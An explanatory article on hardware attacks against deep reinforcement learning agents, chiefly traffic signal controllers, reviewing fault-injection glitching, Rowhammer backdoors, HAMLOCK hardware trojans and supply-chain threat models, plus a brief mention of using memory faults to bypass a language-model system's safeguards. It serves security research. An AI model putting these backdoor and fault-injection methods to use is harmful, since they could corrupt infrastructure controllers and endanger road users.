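# Hardware-level threats to deep reinforcement learning in edge and cloud deployments

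## What does a deployed deep reinforcement learning system consist of, and where can it be attacked?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, self-driving cars, power grids and traffic signals.

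Most work on the security of deep reinforcement learning agents concerns distorted inputs, such as a few altered pixels that push the neural network towards a bad action. But a deployed agent also runs on a chip, stores its learned parameters in memory, and often exchanges data with sensors and servers over a communications network. An attacker who can disturb the chip or rewrite the memory can make the agent act badly without altering its inputs.

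### The learning loop at a junction

A traffic signal controller shows the parts of such a system. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) built one for a single four-way junction. The controller runs on a real microcontroller, and a second computer simulates the traffic. Every five seconds, the second computer sends the junction's state, which is the queue in each lane rounded into coarse bands, giving 256 possible states. The agent sends back one of two phases, which are sets of movements that get a green light together. The reward is the change in the vehicles' total waiting time since the last decision, with a decrease counting as positive.

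The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In this controller, it uses a table of 512 numbers, one for each combination of state and phase. Each number is a Q-value, written Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. To act, the agent looks up the current state and picks the phase with the higher Q-value, called the greedy choice. On 5% of decisions it picks at random instead, because it can only learn a phase's value by trying it.

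After each action the agent corrects one cell of the table:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the junction's new state, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The bracket is therefore a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward plus the highest value in the table for the new state. The learning rate α, 0.1 in this controller, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. The discount factor γ, 0.99 here, makes later rewards count for less, though a reward 100 decisions away, or a little over eight minutes, still carries about 37% of its weight.

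Suppose the cell holds 10, waiting time falls by 4, and the best value in the new state is 8. The new estimate is 4 + 0.99 × 8 = 11.92, and the cell's value becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11.92, or about 10.19. Because the calculation uses another cell of the same table, an error in one cell can spread to the cells that lead to it.

A table is impractical when the input is a camera image or an exact count for every lane. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one Q-value per action. The network's parameters, or weights, are the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Training adjusts them to shrink the gap between the network's Q-value and the bracketed estimate above. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes two additions that keep this training stable. They are a replay memory of past experience, from which the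 algorithm draws random batches, and a second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, which supplies the maximum term. Both take up memory and give an attacker more data to corrupt.

Actor-critic methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use an actor, a network that gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates how good the current state is. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, and PPO limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. Once training ends, only the actor has to run. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) used PPO to set the length of green phases based on counts from fixed roadway sensors. In simulation with traffic volumes from Kuwait, the controller cut average delay by 46% compared with fixed timing and by 34% compared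 with signals that respond to vehicle detectors.

### One decision on its way through the hardware

Alsaqabi's controller is meant for edge deployment, which means that the policy runs on or near the device it controls. In this kind of deployment, a radar or a loop in the road counts vehicles and sends the count by cable or radio to a small computer in a roadside cabinet. The processor writes the count into working memory and then runs inference, which is the use of a trained policy without changing its parameters. It fetches the weights, applies them layer by layer to the observation, and computes a score for each signal phase. It then selects the phase with the best score and sends that phase's number to the equipment that switches the lamps. If the agent is still learning, the processor also receives a reward and overwrites the old weights with updated ones.

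A cloud service puts the memory and processor on a distant machine, so data must cross a network in each direction. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built at a real junction, with a central server instead of a public cloud. Four roadside radars report vehicles to an industrial edge computer, which converts the reports into counts of running and waiting vehicles per lane. These counts travel over fibre-optic Ethernet to a server with one graphics processor. There, a first model repairs unreliable sensor readings, and a controller called FuzzyLight recommends a signal phase. The server returns the recommendation to the edge computer, which checks the phase number and timing before passing it to a commercial signal controller. This route doesn't depend on how the server chooses a phase, so a deep Q-network could replace FuzzyLight.

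The whole process takes about 38 milliseconds of a one-second control interval. Li and colleagues got this figure by adding two separate measurements, 28 milliseconds for the repair model and 10 for the rest. Over a run of just over nine hours, the system delivered a decision in 99.79% of cycles, and none of its recommendations fell outside the signal plan. No attacker was present in these tests, but the results give a sense of how much slack such a system has.

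| Point on the path | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and incoming link | Traffic counts | Counts, through false signals or altered messages | Counts, so that the policy acts on an old queue |
| Memory | Weights, Q-values, replay memory | The same values, for one decision or for good | Access to them, by crowding a shared machine |
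| Processor | Weights or network layout, through power use, radiation or timing | An intermediate result or the final comparison | The whole calculation, by halting the chip |
| Outgoing link | Chosen phases | The phase request | The request, until it no longer suits the traffic |
| Signal equipment | Little that is not visible from the street | The lamps themselves, whatever the policy chose | The switch to the next phase |
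| Reward channel, during learning | Rewards | Rewards, so that the agent learns the wrong lesson | Rewards, so that the wrong action gets the credit |

Behzadan and Munir drew up a similar inventory in 2018. It lists the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the replay memory and the actuator, but not the chip that does the arithmetic.

The rows of the table that matter most depend on where the policy runs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of neural-network hardware in general, that cameras, drones and roadside sensors are often within arm's reach, so an attacker can clip a probe to a power line or hold an antenna near the chip. In a data centre, the attacker is more likely to be another customer on the same machine, who watches the shared cache (fast memory close to the processor) or times how the machine switches between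 customers' jobs. Moving a policy to the cloud therefore makes physical attacks less likely, but it exposes the policy to other customers' software and lengthens the network link.

Where a system calculates the reward also affects how it can be attacked. In the junction experiment of Slooff and colleagues, the simulating computer calculates the reward and sends it to the microcontroller, so an attacker could alter the message but has no reward calculation on the chip to disturb. In their other experiments with tables, on a small grid game, the chip looks up the reward itself, so an attacker could disturb the lookup but has no reward message to alter.

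The last stage can also limit the damage. Real traffic signal programs enforce minimum green times, clearance intervals between conflicting movements and, often, a fixed order of phases. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) modelled such rules in simulation by dropping any forbidden request and holding the current phase. If a filter like that runs on separate hardware, an attacker who fully controls the policy can still badly delay traffic but should not be able to show green to crossing streams. Not all agents have their actions filtered this strictly.

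### What sets these agents apart from classifiers

Much of the experimental evidence on hardware attacks comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. It carries over only in part.

An agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's error on one picture does not affect the next picture. If the agent at the junction keeps the wrong light green, a queue grows and the next decision starts from a worse state, perhaps one that training seldom covered. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that an attack may take several steps to have an effect, which makes it harder to design and its success harder to judge. The damage should therefore be measured by the loss in total reward, or here the minutes that drivers lose, not just by the number of wrong actions. Later actions can also limit the damage,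 because a single bad phase lasts five seconds and an intact policy starts to clear the queue at the next decision.

That recovery assumes the stored policy is still correct. Many agents run with frozen parameters, as most classifiers do, so a temporary processor error can spoil a decision but leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that uses online learning keeps updating its policy while in service and can write the error into memory. In the junction controller, each update of a cell keeps 90% of the old value, so a finite error shrinks to about a tenth of its size after 22 updates, but an infinite value does not shrink at all. The cell is updated only if the traffic brings the agent back to it.

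Learning agents also deliberately take some random actions, which gives an attacker some cover. The junction controller makes 4,000 decisions in each 20,000-second simulated run, and about 200 of them are random. With two phases to choose from, half of those will match the greedy choice, leaving roughly 100 decisions per run that look like mistakes but are not. Behzadan and Munir make the same point about policies that stay partly random after training, where an observer cannot easily tell a manipulated action from an ordinary one.

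A controller must also act on time, because a late action responds to a situation that has passed. Al Rafi and colleagues measured the effect of such delays on traffic controllers. They trained the controllers in one simulator, then moved them to a second, altered setting with one mismatch at a time: noisy or broken detectors, different driving behaviour, restricted phases, or a delay before each action took effect. For the deep Q-network, delay raised travel time more than any other type of mismatch. The delays lasted 20 to 60 seconds, with a decision every 10 seconds, so the result doesn't show the effect of a few milliseconds of network lag. To cause delays this long, an attacker would have to hold messages back for several decisions in a row. Controllers that predicted the state in which their action would take effect recovered most of the lost performance, but the delays in that test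 were constant, and an attacker would have no reason to keep them so.

Deadlines also limit the defender. Wu and colleagues observe that checks for tampering must share the policy's short decision window, and that embedded devices have little computing power to spare.

Finally, many policy networks are tiny. The deep Q-network that Slooff and colleagues ran on their microcontroller for the grid game has 340 weights, which take up 1,360 bytes at four bytes each. The hardware in traffic signal cabinets also limits network size. *SymLight* (2025) describes real-world adoption of deep reinforcement learning for signals as surprisingly low, and attributes this partly to complex networks being too slow and too large for the hardware already installed. Some policy networks are much larger. *Traffic-R1* presents a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning and small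 enough to run on the class of chip found in phones. The model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day.

It is unclear whether a network's small size helps attackers or defenders. An attacker has very little to copy from a network of 340 weights, and each weight probably matters more than it would among billions. But a network that small fits inside the microcontroller, whereas billions of weights need separate memory chips, which are easier to access. Results from large classifiers do not settle the question.

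The October 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues covers attacks on deep reinforcement learning at length but gives hardware security one paragraph. Besides false sensor signals, that paragraph lists three threats to agents at the edge or in the cloud: attackers may manipulate computing resources, tamper with data in transmission or steal model parameters. The first could mean anything from disturbing a processor to overloading a server. The sentence listing the threats cites no experiment, and the remedies that follow are proposals for future research. They include trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. Thirteen months later, Slooff and colleagues tabulated earlier fault-injection attacks on machine learning, which deliberately make hardware compute or store a wrong value. None of the attacks in their table targeted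 a reinforcement learning agent.

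## Which attackers have researchers assumed?

Wu and colleagues list what could happen to an agent at the edge or in the cloud, but not who could do it or what they would need. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which states what an attacker can reach, what they know, when they act and what they want. The same damage poses a different threat if the attacker owns the device than if they can only send it queries.

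### The parts of a threat model

Behzadan and Munir wrote a general threat model for deep reinforcement learning in 2018. It covers all four parts, though it predates most work on hardware attacks against neural networks.

Access covers whatever the attacker can observe or change. Behzadan and Munir call attackers passive if those attackers only observe, for instance to work out the policy from its inputs and actions, and active if they interfere. An active attacker also has a budget, which limits the interference. In Behzadan and Munir's example, an attacker who distorts camera images can alter only a limited number of pixels per frame, and only one in every N frames. In a hardware attack, the budget might be the number of bits the attacker can flip.

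An attacker may know about the agent or its environment. Knowledge of the agent includes its parameters, learning algorithm and reward function. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows enough about the agent to calculate exactly what to change, and black-box otherwise. An attacker can also know the environment without knowing the agent. For example, someone who has watched a road junction for a month may predict its queues well but know nothing about the traffic-light controller's weights.

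Researchers assume that an attack happens during either training or inference. Behzadan and Munir define inference-phase attacks as ones that do not change the learned policy or the stored experience. This definition covers an attack that distorts a camera image, but not one that flips a bit in the stored weights of a frozen policy, because the flip changes the policy after training has finished. The distinction is even less clear in online learning, where training and inference overlap.

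Behzadan and Munir sort attackers' goals by the three standard properties of computer security. Attackers breach confidentiality when they learn the policy, the reward function or the training method. They breach integrity when they make the agent learn or do something its designer did not intend, and availability when they stop it from learning or acting when it needs to. At a junction, for example, attackers might copy the traffic light controller, make it give the wrong queue a green light, or stop it from responding. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) also separates targeted attacks, which force one chosen action, from untargeted attacks, which only have to make the agent behave badly.

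### Five attackers

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ranked the access that attackers can have to AI systems built from several language models, databases and software tools. The weakest attacker has remote software access and can only send queries through a public interface. Privileged software access adds control of the operating system or the layer beneath it. Digital hardware access lets the attacker read a chip's performance counters or run programs alongside the victim's on a shared machine. Physical access is the strongest, and Banerjee and colleagues consider it common at the edge, where an untrusted owner may possess the device.

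The ranking concerns machines more than models, so most of it also applies to reinforcement learning. It has no level for an attacker on the network between an agent and its sensors, a position that matters more for a traffic controller than for a chatbot. The survey lists the chip's manufacturer elsewhere, among the parties that the system's owner may have to trust.

| Attacker | What they must reach | What they must know beforehand | What they can gain | Reinforcement learning agent attacked? | Hardware or simulation? |
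|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person holding the device | Power supply, clock or the space around the chip | When the targeted calculation runs | Wrong actions, wrong lessons, secret parameters | Yes: Slooff and colleagues, tabular Q-learning | Real microcontroller |
| Another tenant on the same cloud machine | Shared memory or cache | For precise bit flips, the parameters and where they sit in memory | Altered weights, clues to the network's layout | Yes: Vyas, deep agents trained with PPO | Simulated bit flips |
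| Someone on the network path | Messages to or from the agent | The message format and, for the most precise attacks, the parameters | Wrong actions, corrupted learning, delays | Yes: deep Q-networks | Simulation |
| Customer who can only query the policy | The query interface | The form of the inputs and outputs | A copy of the policy | Yes: deep policies | Simulation |
| Supplier | The chip design, the model file or the training code | Usually the parameters and some typical inputs | A hidden backdoor | Through the model, yes: deep agents playing Atari games. Through the chip, no known case | Model: simulation. Chip: a circuit design, with image classifiers as victims |

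In the simulated attacks, researchers assume the attacker already has the necessary access. In a typical man-in-the-middle experiment, they change the agent's observation inside the simulation program, without breaking into a network. These experiments show how much damage an attacker could do with that access, but not how hard it would be to get.

### Two ways of sorting attackers

Vyas concentrates on backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image, is present in the input. The thesis defines a successful backdoor by its effect on reward. Let R(π, E) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment E. Let π* be a clean policy, π′ the backdoored one, and E′ the same environment with the trigger in it. The attacker wants

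|R(π\*, E) − R(π′, E)| < ε₁, with R(π\*, E) − R(π′, E′) as large as possible,

where ε₁ is a small number. The first condition keeps the backdoor out of sight in ordinary testing, and the second expression is the damage. Vyas adds that the trigger should barely affect a clean policy, so that |R(π\*, E) − R(π\*, E′)| < ε₂. Otherwise, the loss might come from the patch blocking the agent's view.

Vyas then classifies published backdoor attacks by the rights each one requires. The table lists the stage of each attack, how much the attacker knows about the model, and whether the attacker knows how the environment moves from state to state. It also shows whether the attacker has access to the code, replay memory, weights and environment, and whether the attacker can alter states, actions or rewards.

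Behzadan and Munir's 2018 threat model starts instead from the part of the learning loop that the attacker disturbs, and treats the reward signal as a single point of attack. Vyas, however, follows TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack on deep agents, in distinguishing two attackers who could corrupt the reward. A "strong" attacker runs the training service and controls every state, action and reward. A "weak" attacker can only tamper with the environment of a client who trains locally, and so cannot alter the actions.

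The rights-based table is more useful to an operator deciding which attackers to worry about, but it covers only attacks that implant a behaviour. It leaves out copying the policy and stopping it from responding, which are both among Behzadan and Munir's three goals.

Neither scheme has a category for access to hardware. In the InfRLhammer attack, Vyas simulates Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring rows very frequently. The table labels this attack "post-training", the same label as for an attack that edits the model file before delivery. But a Rowhammer attacker needs a vulnerable memory chip and a way to run code near it, while an attacker who edits the model file needs permission to change it.

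### Full knowledge and perfect timing

Vyas presents InfRLhammer as one of the lowest-privilege backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning because the attacker does not interfere with training. The attacker must still know the network's architecture and the value of every parameter, have a small set of ordinary observations, and be able to put the trigger where the agent will see it.

How hard it is for an attacker to learn a policy's weights depends on where the policy came from. Vyas's experiments attacked agents from RLZoo, a public collection of pretrained policies. Anyone can download these policies, so an attacker can get the weights of any that an operator deploys unchanged. If a city trains its own controller, the attacker would first have to steal the weights. Model extraction, which builds a copy of a policy from its observed inputs and outputs, would probably not be enough.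 Two networks can choose the same actions with quite different weights, and an attacker who flips bits needs to know the weights that are actually in memory.

Attacks on inputs can succeed with less access to the target. Behzadan and Munir describe a simulated attack in which the attacker trained a separate deep Q-network on the same task, using the target's reward function. More than 70% of the misleading inputs crafted for one network also worked on the other.

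Studies of physical attacks often assume that the attacker knows when the targeted calculation will run. A voltage or clock glitch is a very brief disturbance that must coincide with the right instruction. In the laboratory, researchers often write the victim's firmware so that it switches on an output pin just before the calculation, and the glitching equipment times the glitch from that signal. A commercial controller would not normally provide such a signal, so an attacker would have to work out the timing from outside, perhaps from the chip's power use or the arrival of a message. A controller that receives a new traffic count every five seconds gives a rough cue, but the imprecision means more failed attempts, some of which may crash the chip or alert the operator. Success rates measured with a supplied signal are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker at a roadside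 cabinet should expect.

### Attackers who combine steps

An attacker may also start with little access and gain more. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the earlier ranking to remote, privileged and hardware attackers, and describes how an attacker can move from one category to the next. A remote customer exploits a software flaw to gain privileges, and can then use the precise timers and performance counters that some hardware attacks require.

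The 2024 survey by Banerjee and colleagues sketches a shorter route. A malicious query triggers a bug in a software library, and the bug makes the machine repeatedly access the memory next to the model's weights, which flips bits in the weights. The attacker never runs their own program on the machine. In the table above, they would start as a customer and gain the powers of a cloud tenant.

Chains of this kind require less initial access, but each added step can fail. In the *Cascade* case study, Banerjee and colleagues combined a software flaw with memory faults to get past the safeguards of a language-model system. They calculated success rates of 57% to 77% by multiplying their own results by bit-flip rates from earlier papers, which is valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Neither paper tests a reinforcement learning agent. A traffic controller that accepts only a fixed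 list of vehicle counts probably gives an attacker fewer ways to craft a malicious query than a chatbot does, though the networking software around it may have flaws.

### The supplier

A supplier can attack without breaking in, because the operator installs the supplier's work voluntarily. Vyas cites two incidents that make this kind of access plausible for software. In December 2022, an attacker got a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by giving it the name of an internal component. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor that a contributor had placed in the compression tool XZ Utils after spending a long time earning the project's trust. Both attackers reached software that developers install without reading, though they did not alter a policy.

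A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between such a circuit and the model running on the chip. They consider custom chips, including reprogrammable ones, for edge devices, but not ordinary processors or graphics cards.

In one scenario, the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered and then sends it to a dishonest manufacturer. The attacker must therefore control two links in the supply chain or have an accomplice. In the other scenario, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it while building the chip, so the attack requires only one dishonest company. That company also receives the weights as part of the order, so the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge needs almost no further justification, whereas it is hard to justify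 for a cloud tenant.

The attack works in three steps:

1. The supplier changes the weights of one to three neurons so that their outputs become unusually high when the trigger is in the picture. The rest of the network still classifies the picture correctly.
2. A small circuit on the chip checks a few bits of those outputs. Computers store such numbers with separate bits for the sign and the rough size, so the circuit can compare bits without doing any arithmetic.
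3. When the outputs pass a threshold, another circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class, and the chip picks that class.

The model must also be altered because an ordinary backdoor spreads its response over many neurons. A circuit that checked them all would be much larger and easier to find.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents, using handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of photographs. In software alone, the networks assigned at most 0.6% of pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class. With the trojan active, the figure was 100% when one neuron carried the signal and between 93% and 100% when three did. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

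The evidence that the trojan would go unnoticed is weaker. Amgain and colleagues used a design tool to estimate its size and power use for an older, 45-nanometre process, but did not manufacture a chip. In these estimates, the trojan took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. It used 0.05% or less of the power on two of the three chip designs, but 3.4% on the smallest. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide the trojan, but they ran no hardware detection tests. The circuit stays the same size whatever the model, so it would stand out more on a chip built for a tiny policy network.

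In tests of software defences, two scanners for backdoored models missed HAMLOCK every time, but they also missed the conventional backdoor used for comparison, so this result is little evidence that the split design helps the attack evade detection. Tests of two tools that examine individual inputs are more informative. These tools caught 81% to 100% of triggered inputs for the conventional backdoor but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK, because they inspected the model without the trojan, and that model gives the right answer even when the trigger is present. Retraining also failed because there was no wrong answer to correct, and the attack still worked at least 89% of the time afterwards.

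In principle, the design could also work against a deep Q-network. The network picks the action with the highest Q-value, much as a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a circuit that raises one output could force the corresponding action. Amgain and colleagues also describe trojans that activate after a sequence of triggers or a set period of use, which would suit an attack on an agent that runs for months. They tested only simple combinations of two triggers.

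An agent might be a harder target in other ways. Over a long run, an altered neuron has more chances to respond to something other than the trigger. A loss of accuracy that hardly matters in a classifier could also add up over thousands of decisions and noticeably lower the total reward. Many small policies also run on ordinary microcontrollers, like the one in the junction experiment of Slooff and colleagues, and HAMLOCK does not cover those chips.

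## What happens when an attacker disturbs the chip while the agent learns or acts?

An attacker can make an ordinary microcontroller compute wrongly by glitching its supply voltage or clock, without adding anything to its design. Researchers first used such faults to extract keys from encryption chips, and later to make image classifiers give wrong answers.

### How a glitch produces a wrong value

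A processor works in steps that a clock sets. In each step, electrical signals leave one group of small storage cells, called registers, and pass through the logic gates that do the calculation. They must reach the next group of registers before the clock ticks again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*, give the condition as

T_clock > t_register + t_logic + t_setup − t_skew

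T_clock is the time between two clock ticks, t_register is the time the signal takes to leave the first register, and t_logic is the delay along the slowest path through the gates. t_setup is the short time the signal must stay stable before the tick, and t_skew corrects for the tick reaching the two registers at slightly different moments.

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds. A signal takes 1 nanosecond to leave the register and 7 to pass through the logic, the setup time is 1, and there is no clock skew. The total is 9 nanoseconds, which leaves 1 to spare. A clock glitch might shorten one cycle to 8 nanoseconds, so the next register captures the signal before the calculation has finished. A voltage glitch doesn't change the clock but slows the gates, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the logic now takes 9 nanoseconds, the total is 11 and the register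 again captures an unfinished result.

The damage depends on what the processor was doing when the attacker disturbed it. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) traces faults through the stages of fetching an instruction, decoding it, executing it and storing the result. A wrong bit in the fetched instruction turns it into a different one. If the new instruction does nothing useful, the program has in effect skipped a step. A wrong bit in a comparison can send the program down the wrong branch, and a wrong bit in a memory address makes the processor load an unrelated number.

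Both methods affect the whole chip at once, so the attacker targets a particular computation by timing the disturbance. They also require contact with the device. Yuce and colleagues note that an attacker cannot glitch the clock this way if the chip generates it internally. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs roughly $50 to $600. They put the success rate at about 1.4%, based on one earlier experiment, compared with nearly 100% for lasers. Lasers can cost far more, however, and require the attacker to open the chip's package.

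### Five agents on one microcontroller

Slooff and colleagues applied both methods to agents running on a real microcontroller, using a commercial research tool to produce the glitches. Most of their experiments used Frozen Lake, a standard test game in which the agent must cross a grid of 16 cells without falling into a hole. The agent can move left, down, right or up, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move.

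They wrote five versions of the agent:

- Standard Q-learning keeps a table of 64 Q-values, one for each cell and move.
- Robust Q-learning also uses a table but learns more cautiously, in case the environment differs from the one it trained in.
- Resilient Q-learning keeps three copies of the table and takes a majority vote.
- Linear Q-learning replaces the table with weighted sums of features, such as the agent's coordinates.
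- Deep Q-learning uses the network of 340 weights described earlier.

The threat model's assumptions help the attacker considerably. The attacker knows the code but not the learned values, and the firmware supplies a timing signal that a commercial controller would normally lack. A real attacker would also have to practise on an identical chip beforehand.

### Faults while the agent is learning

In the standard agent, voltage glitches corrupted the reward as the chip read it from memory. The most common wrong value was about 2.123. Other glitches produced a number below −10³⁷ or NaN ("not a number"), a code computers use for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. The stored rewards stayed intact, so each glitch directly corrupted only one update.

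Clock glitches had no visible effect on this step. In earlier experiments cited by Liu and colleagues, the two methods produced identical faults, but on a different kind of chip. Slooff and colleagues suggest that reading one stored number is too simple and quick for a timing error to disturb.

Glitches also changed how the agent explored. A learning agent compares a random number with a threshold to choose between a random move and the greedy one. The most consistent voltage glitch made an agent set to always move randomly take the greedy branch in 17 of 20 attempts. The same glitch switched the agent from greedy to random in only 2 of 20. Clock glitches could force either branch more reliably. An agent that never explores may settle on a poor route early in training, but Slooff and colleagues did not measure how the glitches affected what the agent learned.

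Disturbing the update did the most damage, because its result goes straight into the Q-table. Both methods raised or lowered Q-values and could also produce NaN or infinity. Clock glitches were more repeatable. Many different glitches at the same point in the calculation gave the same wrong result, so an attacker could choose among the possible wrong values by timing the glitch.

### Why some errors fade and others spread

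The standard agent on the grid used a learning rate α of 0.7 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the chip misreads a reward of 0 as 2.123, the update adds 0.7 × 2.123, or about 1.49, to the Q-value. No correct Q-value in this game is above 1, so the agent rates the affected move above any other. But each later update keeps only 30% of the old value, so if the target stays fixed, the error falls to 0.45 after one correct update, 0.13 after two and 0.04 after three.

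A greedy agent also helps correct an overestimate, because it keeps choosing the overrated move and updating its value. An underestimate can last longer, because the agent avoids the move and updates its value only when it explores.

Very large finite errors fade in the same way, but slowly. An error of 10³⁰ needs about 58 updates to fall below 1 at a learning rate of 0.7, and more than 650 at the junction controller's rate of 0.1. Meanwhile, the max operator in the update rule passes part of the error to the states that lead to the affected one.

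Infinity never fades, because 30% of infinity is still infinity. Suppose that moving right from cell 4 has an infinite Q-value. When the agent next moves from cell 0 to cell 4, the update looks up the highest Q-value in cell 4 and calculates

0.3 × Q(0, down) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.9 × ∞) = ∞

Moving down from cell 0 now has an infinite value too, and so can any move that leads to cell 0. Negative infinity spreads less easily because it doesn't affect the maximum as long as another move in the same cell has a finite value, though the agent will avoid the affected move.

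A value that becomes NaN does not recover either, because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Whether the NaN spreads depends on how the code picks the best move. The agent starts with move 0 (left) and switches only if another move has a higher value, and every comparison with NaN is false. If the value of move 0 is NaN, no other move can replace it, so the agent keeps going left and the updates spread the NaN to other cells. The greedy policy never picks any other move whose value is NaN, so in that case the error stays where it is.

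Slooff and colleagues measured recovery in the linear agents by simulating errors in the weights. They wrote in one wrong value at a time, then gave the agent up to 600 more games to relearn an optimal policy. The finite values ranged from −10³⁰ to 10³⁰. The table counts only errors that changed the policy.

| Features | What one weight affects | Agents that recovered from a finite error | Agents that recovered from infinity or NaN |
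|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One move in one cell | 23 of 23 | 2 of 30 |
| 8 | One move in many cells | 26 of 56 | 4 of 29 |
| 4 | One move in many cells | 35 of 48 | 4 of 25 |

With 16 features, half of the agents that recovered from a finite error did so within three games, but the slowest took 469. Recovery rates were lower with fewer features, but the three agents also used different maps and learning rates, so we can't tell whether sharing weights between cells makes an agent fragile. The agent with 8 features, for example, had a learning rate of 0.001, so it would unlearn an error slowly in any case. The difference between finite and non-finite errors is much clearer, since it appears within each of the three agents.

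Linear agents also turn infinity into NaN, because their update subtracts the current estimate from the new one, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. In one example, a single infinite weight left two of the four moves with NaN values, and the agent could no longer reach the goal by acting greedily.

### One infinite value at a junction

The most striking result concerns the traffic signal controller, which is a tabular agent rather than a deep one. The experiment used a real microcontroller and real glitches, but simulated traffic.

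Slooff and colleagues glitched the controller's updates until one cell of its table held positive infinity. They then stopped glitching and let the controller continue to learn for 100 simulated runs, but it did not recover. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, a 148-fold increase, and the average queue grew from about 7 stationary vehicles to 35. An undisturbed controller that started from the same table stayed at about 133 seconds. They repeated the experiment only three times, but the results were consistent.

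By the end, only about 20 of the table's 512 cells, or 4%, held non-finite values. They did so much damage because the infinity had spread to the few states that a congested junction keeps returning to. An infinite value exceeds any finite one, so the controller can keep choosing the same phase however long the other queue becomes. Trying the other phase at random may not help. If that phase leads to another affected state, its value also becomes infinite, and comparing the two values no longer identifies the better phase.

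The 148-fold figure describes the worst kind of fault. Most of the finite errors that glitches caused in this controller gave values close to the correct one, and the largest reached −21.7. At a learning rate of 0.1, errors of that size should fade over a few dozen updates. Slooff and colleagues did not measure how these errors affected traffic.

They could also read the table to see when an infinite value had entered it, whereas an attacker at the roadside would have to judge that from the traffic. But the attacker could then leave, and the device would keep running without a crash to alert the operator. Restarting the device from a clean copy of the table should remove the error, unless the device has since saved the corrupted table.

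### A single training step in a deep agent

The deep agent's training was just as vulnerable to voltage glitches. Slooff and colleagues took the network's weights from an early, a middle and a late point in training. From each point, they ran one training step on the microcontroller and glitched the chip while it was updating the weights. The glitches changed the weights in 29% to 35% of search trials. Each trial included three attempts with the same settings, so the rate for a single glitch could be lower.

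In the worst trial at each of the three points, all 340 weights became NaN. The network then loses everything it learned, and more training cannot repair it, because any correction to a NaN weight gives NaN again. Slooff and colleagues did not trace how one glitch affected every weight, but it may have corrupted a value used in all the weight updates.

A less complete failure could probably end the same way. A single NaN weight in the network's last layer makes the Q-value of one move NaN in every state, whereas a NaN in a table starts out in one cell. At each step, the training method compares all four predicted Q-values with their targets, even though only the chosen move has a new target. The NaN would therefore enter the error signal whichever move the agent had made, and could reach the rest of the network within a few steps. This follows from the arithmetic, but Slooff and colleagues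 did not test it. They also did not use a deep network to control the junction, so the effect of such a fault on traffic there is unmeasured.

### Wrong actions from an intact policy

After training, a glitch can still change the agent's decision without altering the stored policy. On the grid, some voltage glitches forced a particular move regardless of which move the agent should have made. Slooff and colleagues examined 37 glitch settings in three cells. Nine settings produced "up" in 92% to 100% of the attempts that did not crash the chip, and three of those did so every time. Other moves were harder to force, with success rates of 40% to 60%.

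Some glitches made the agent return a move number that does not exist. The effect depends on the equipment that receives it. The edge computer that Li and colleagues installed at a real junction checks the phase number and would presumably reject an invalid one, but code that uses the number without checking it might behave unpredictably.

In the broadest search, the deep agent made at least one wrong move in 454 of 103,437 trials, or 0.44%. Finer searches of two parts of the calculation raised this to 2.15% and 2.95%. These percentages measure how often a search found a working glitch, so they don't give the chance of success for an attacker who already has one. A search of 10,000 trials took about four to eight hours, and an attacker could run it at home on a duplicate device.

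The deep agent's low rates do not show that neural networks are safer. The network takes about 32,000 clock cycles to make a decision, compared with 376 for the table, and the searches tried only about 4% of the possible moments. Most of the successful glitches also came before or just as the first layer started, so they may have disturbed a preparatory step rather than the Q-values.

Glitches did not reliably change the two-phase traffic controller's decisions at inference. Slooff and colleagues glitched the chip 4,520 times in each of two states while the controller was choosing a phase. The choice never changed, and 99% to 100% of the attempts crashed the chip. A wider search found a few glitches that appeared to change the phase, but none worked again when repeated. In a final test of all 256 states, no glitch changed the phase in most attempts.

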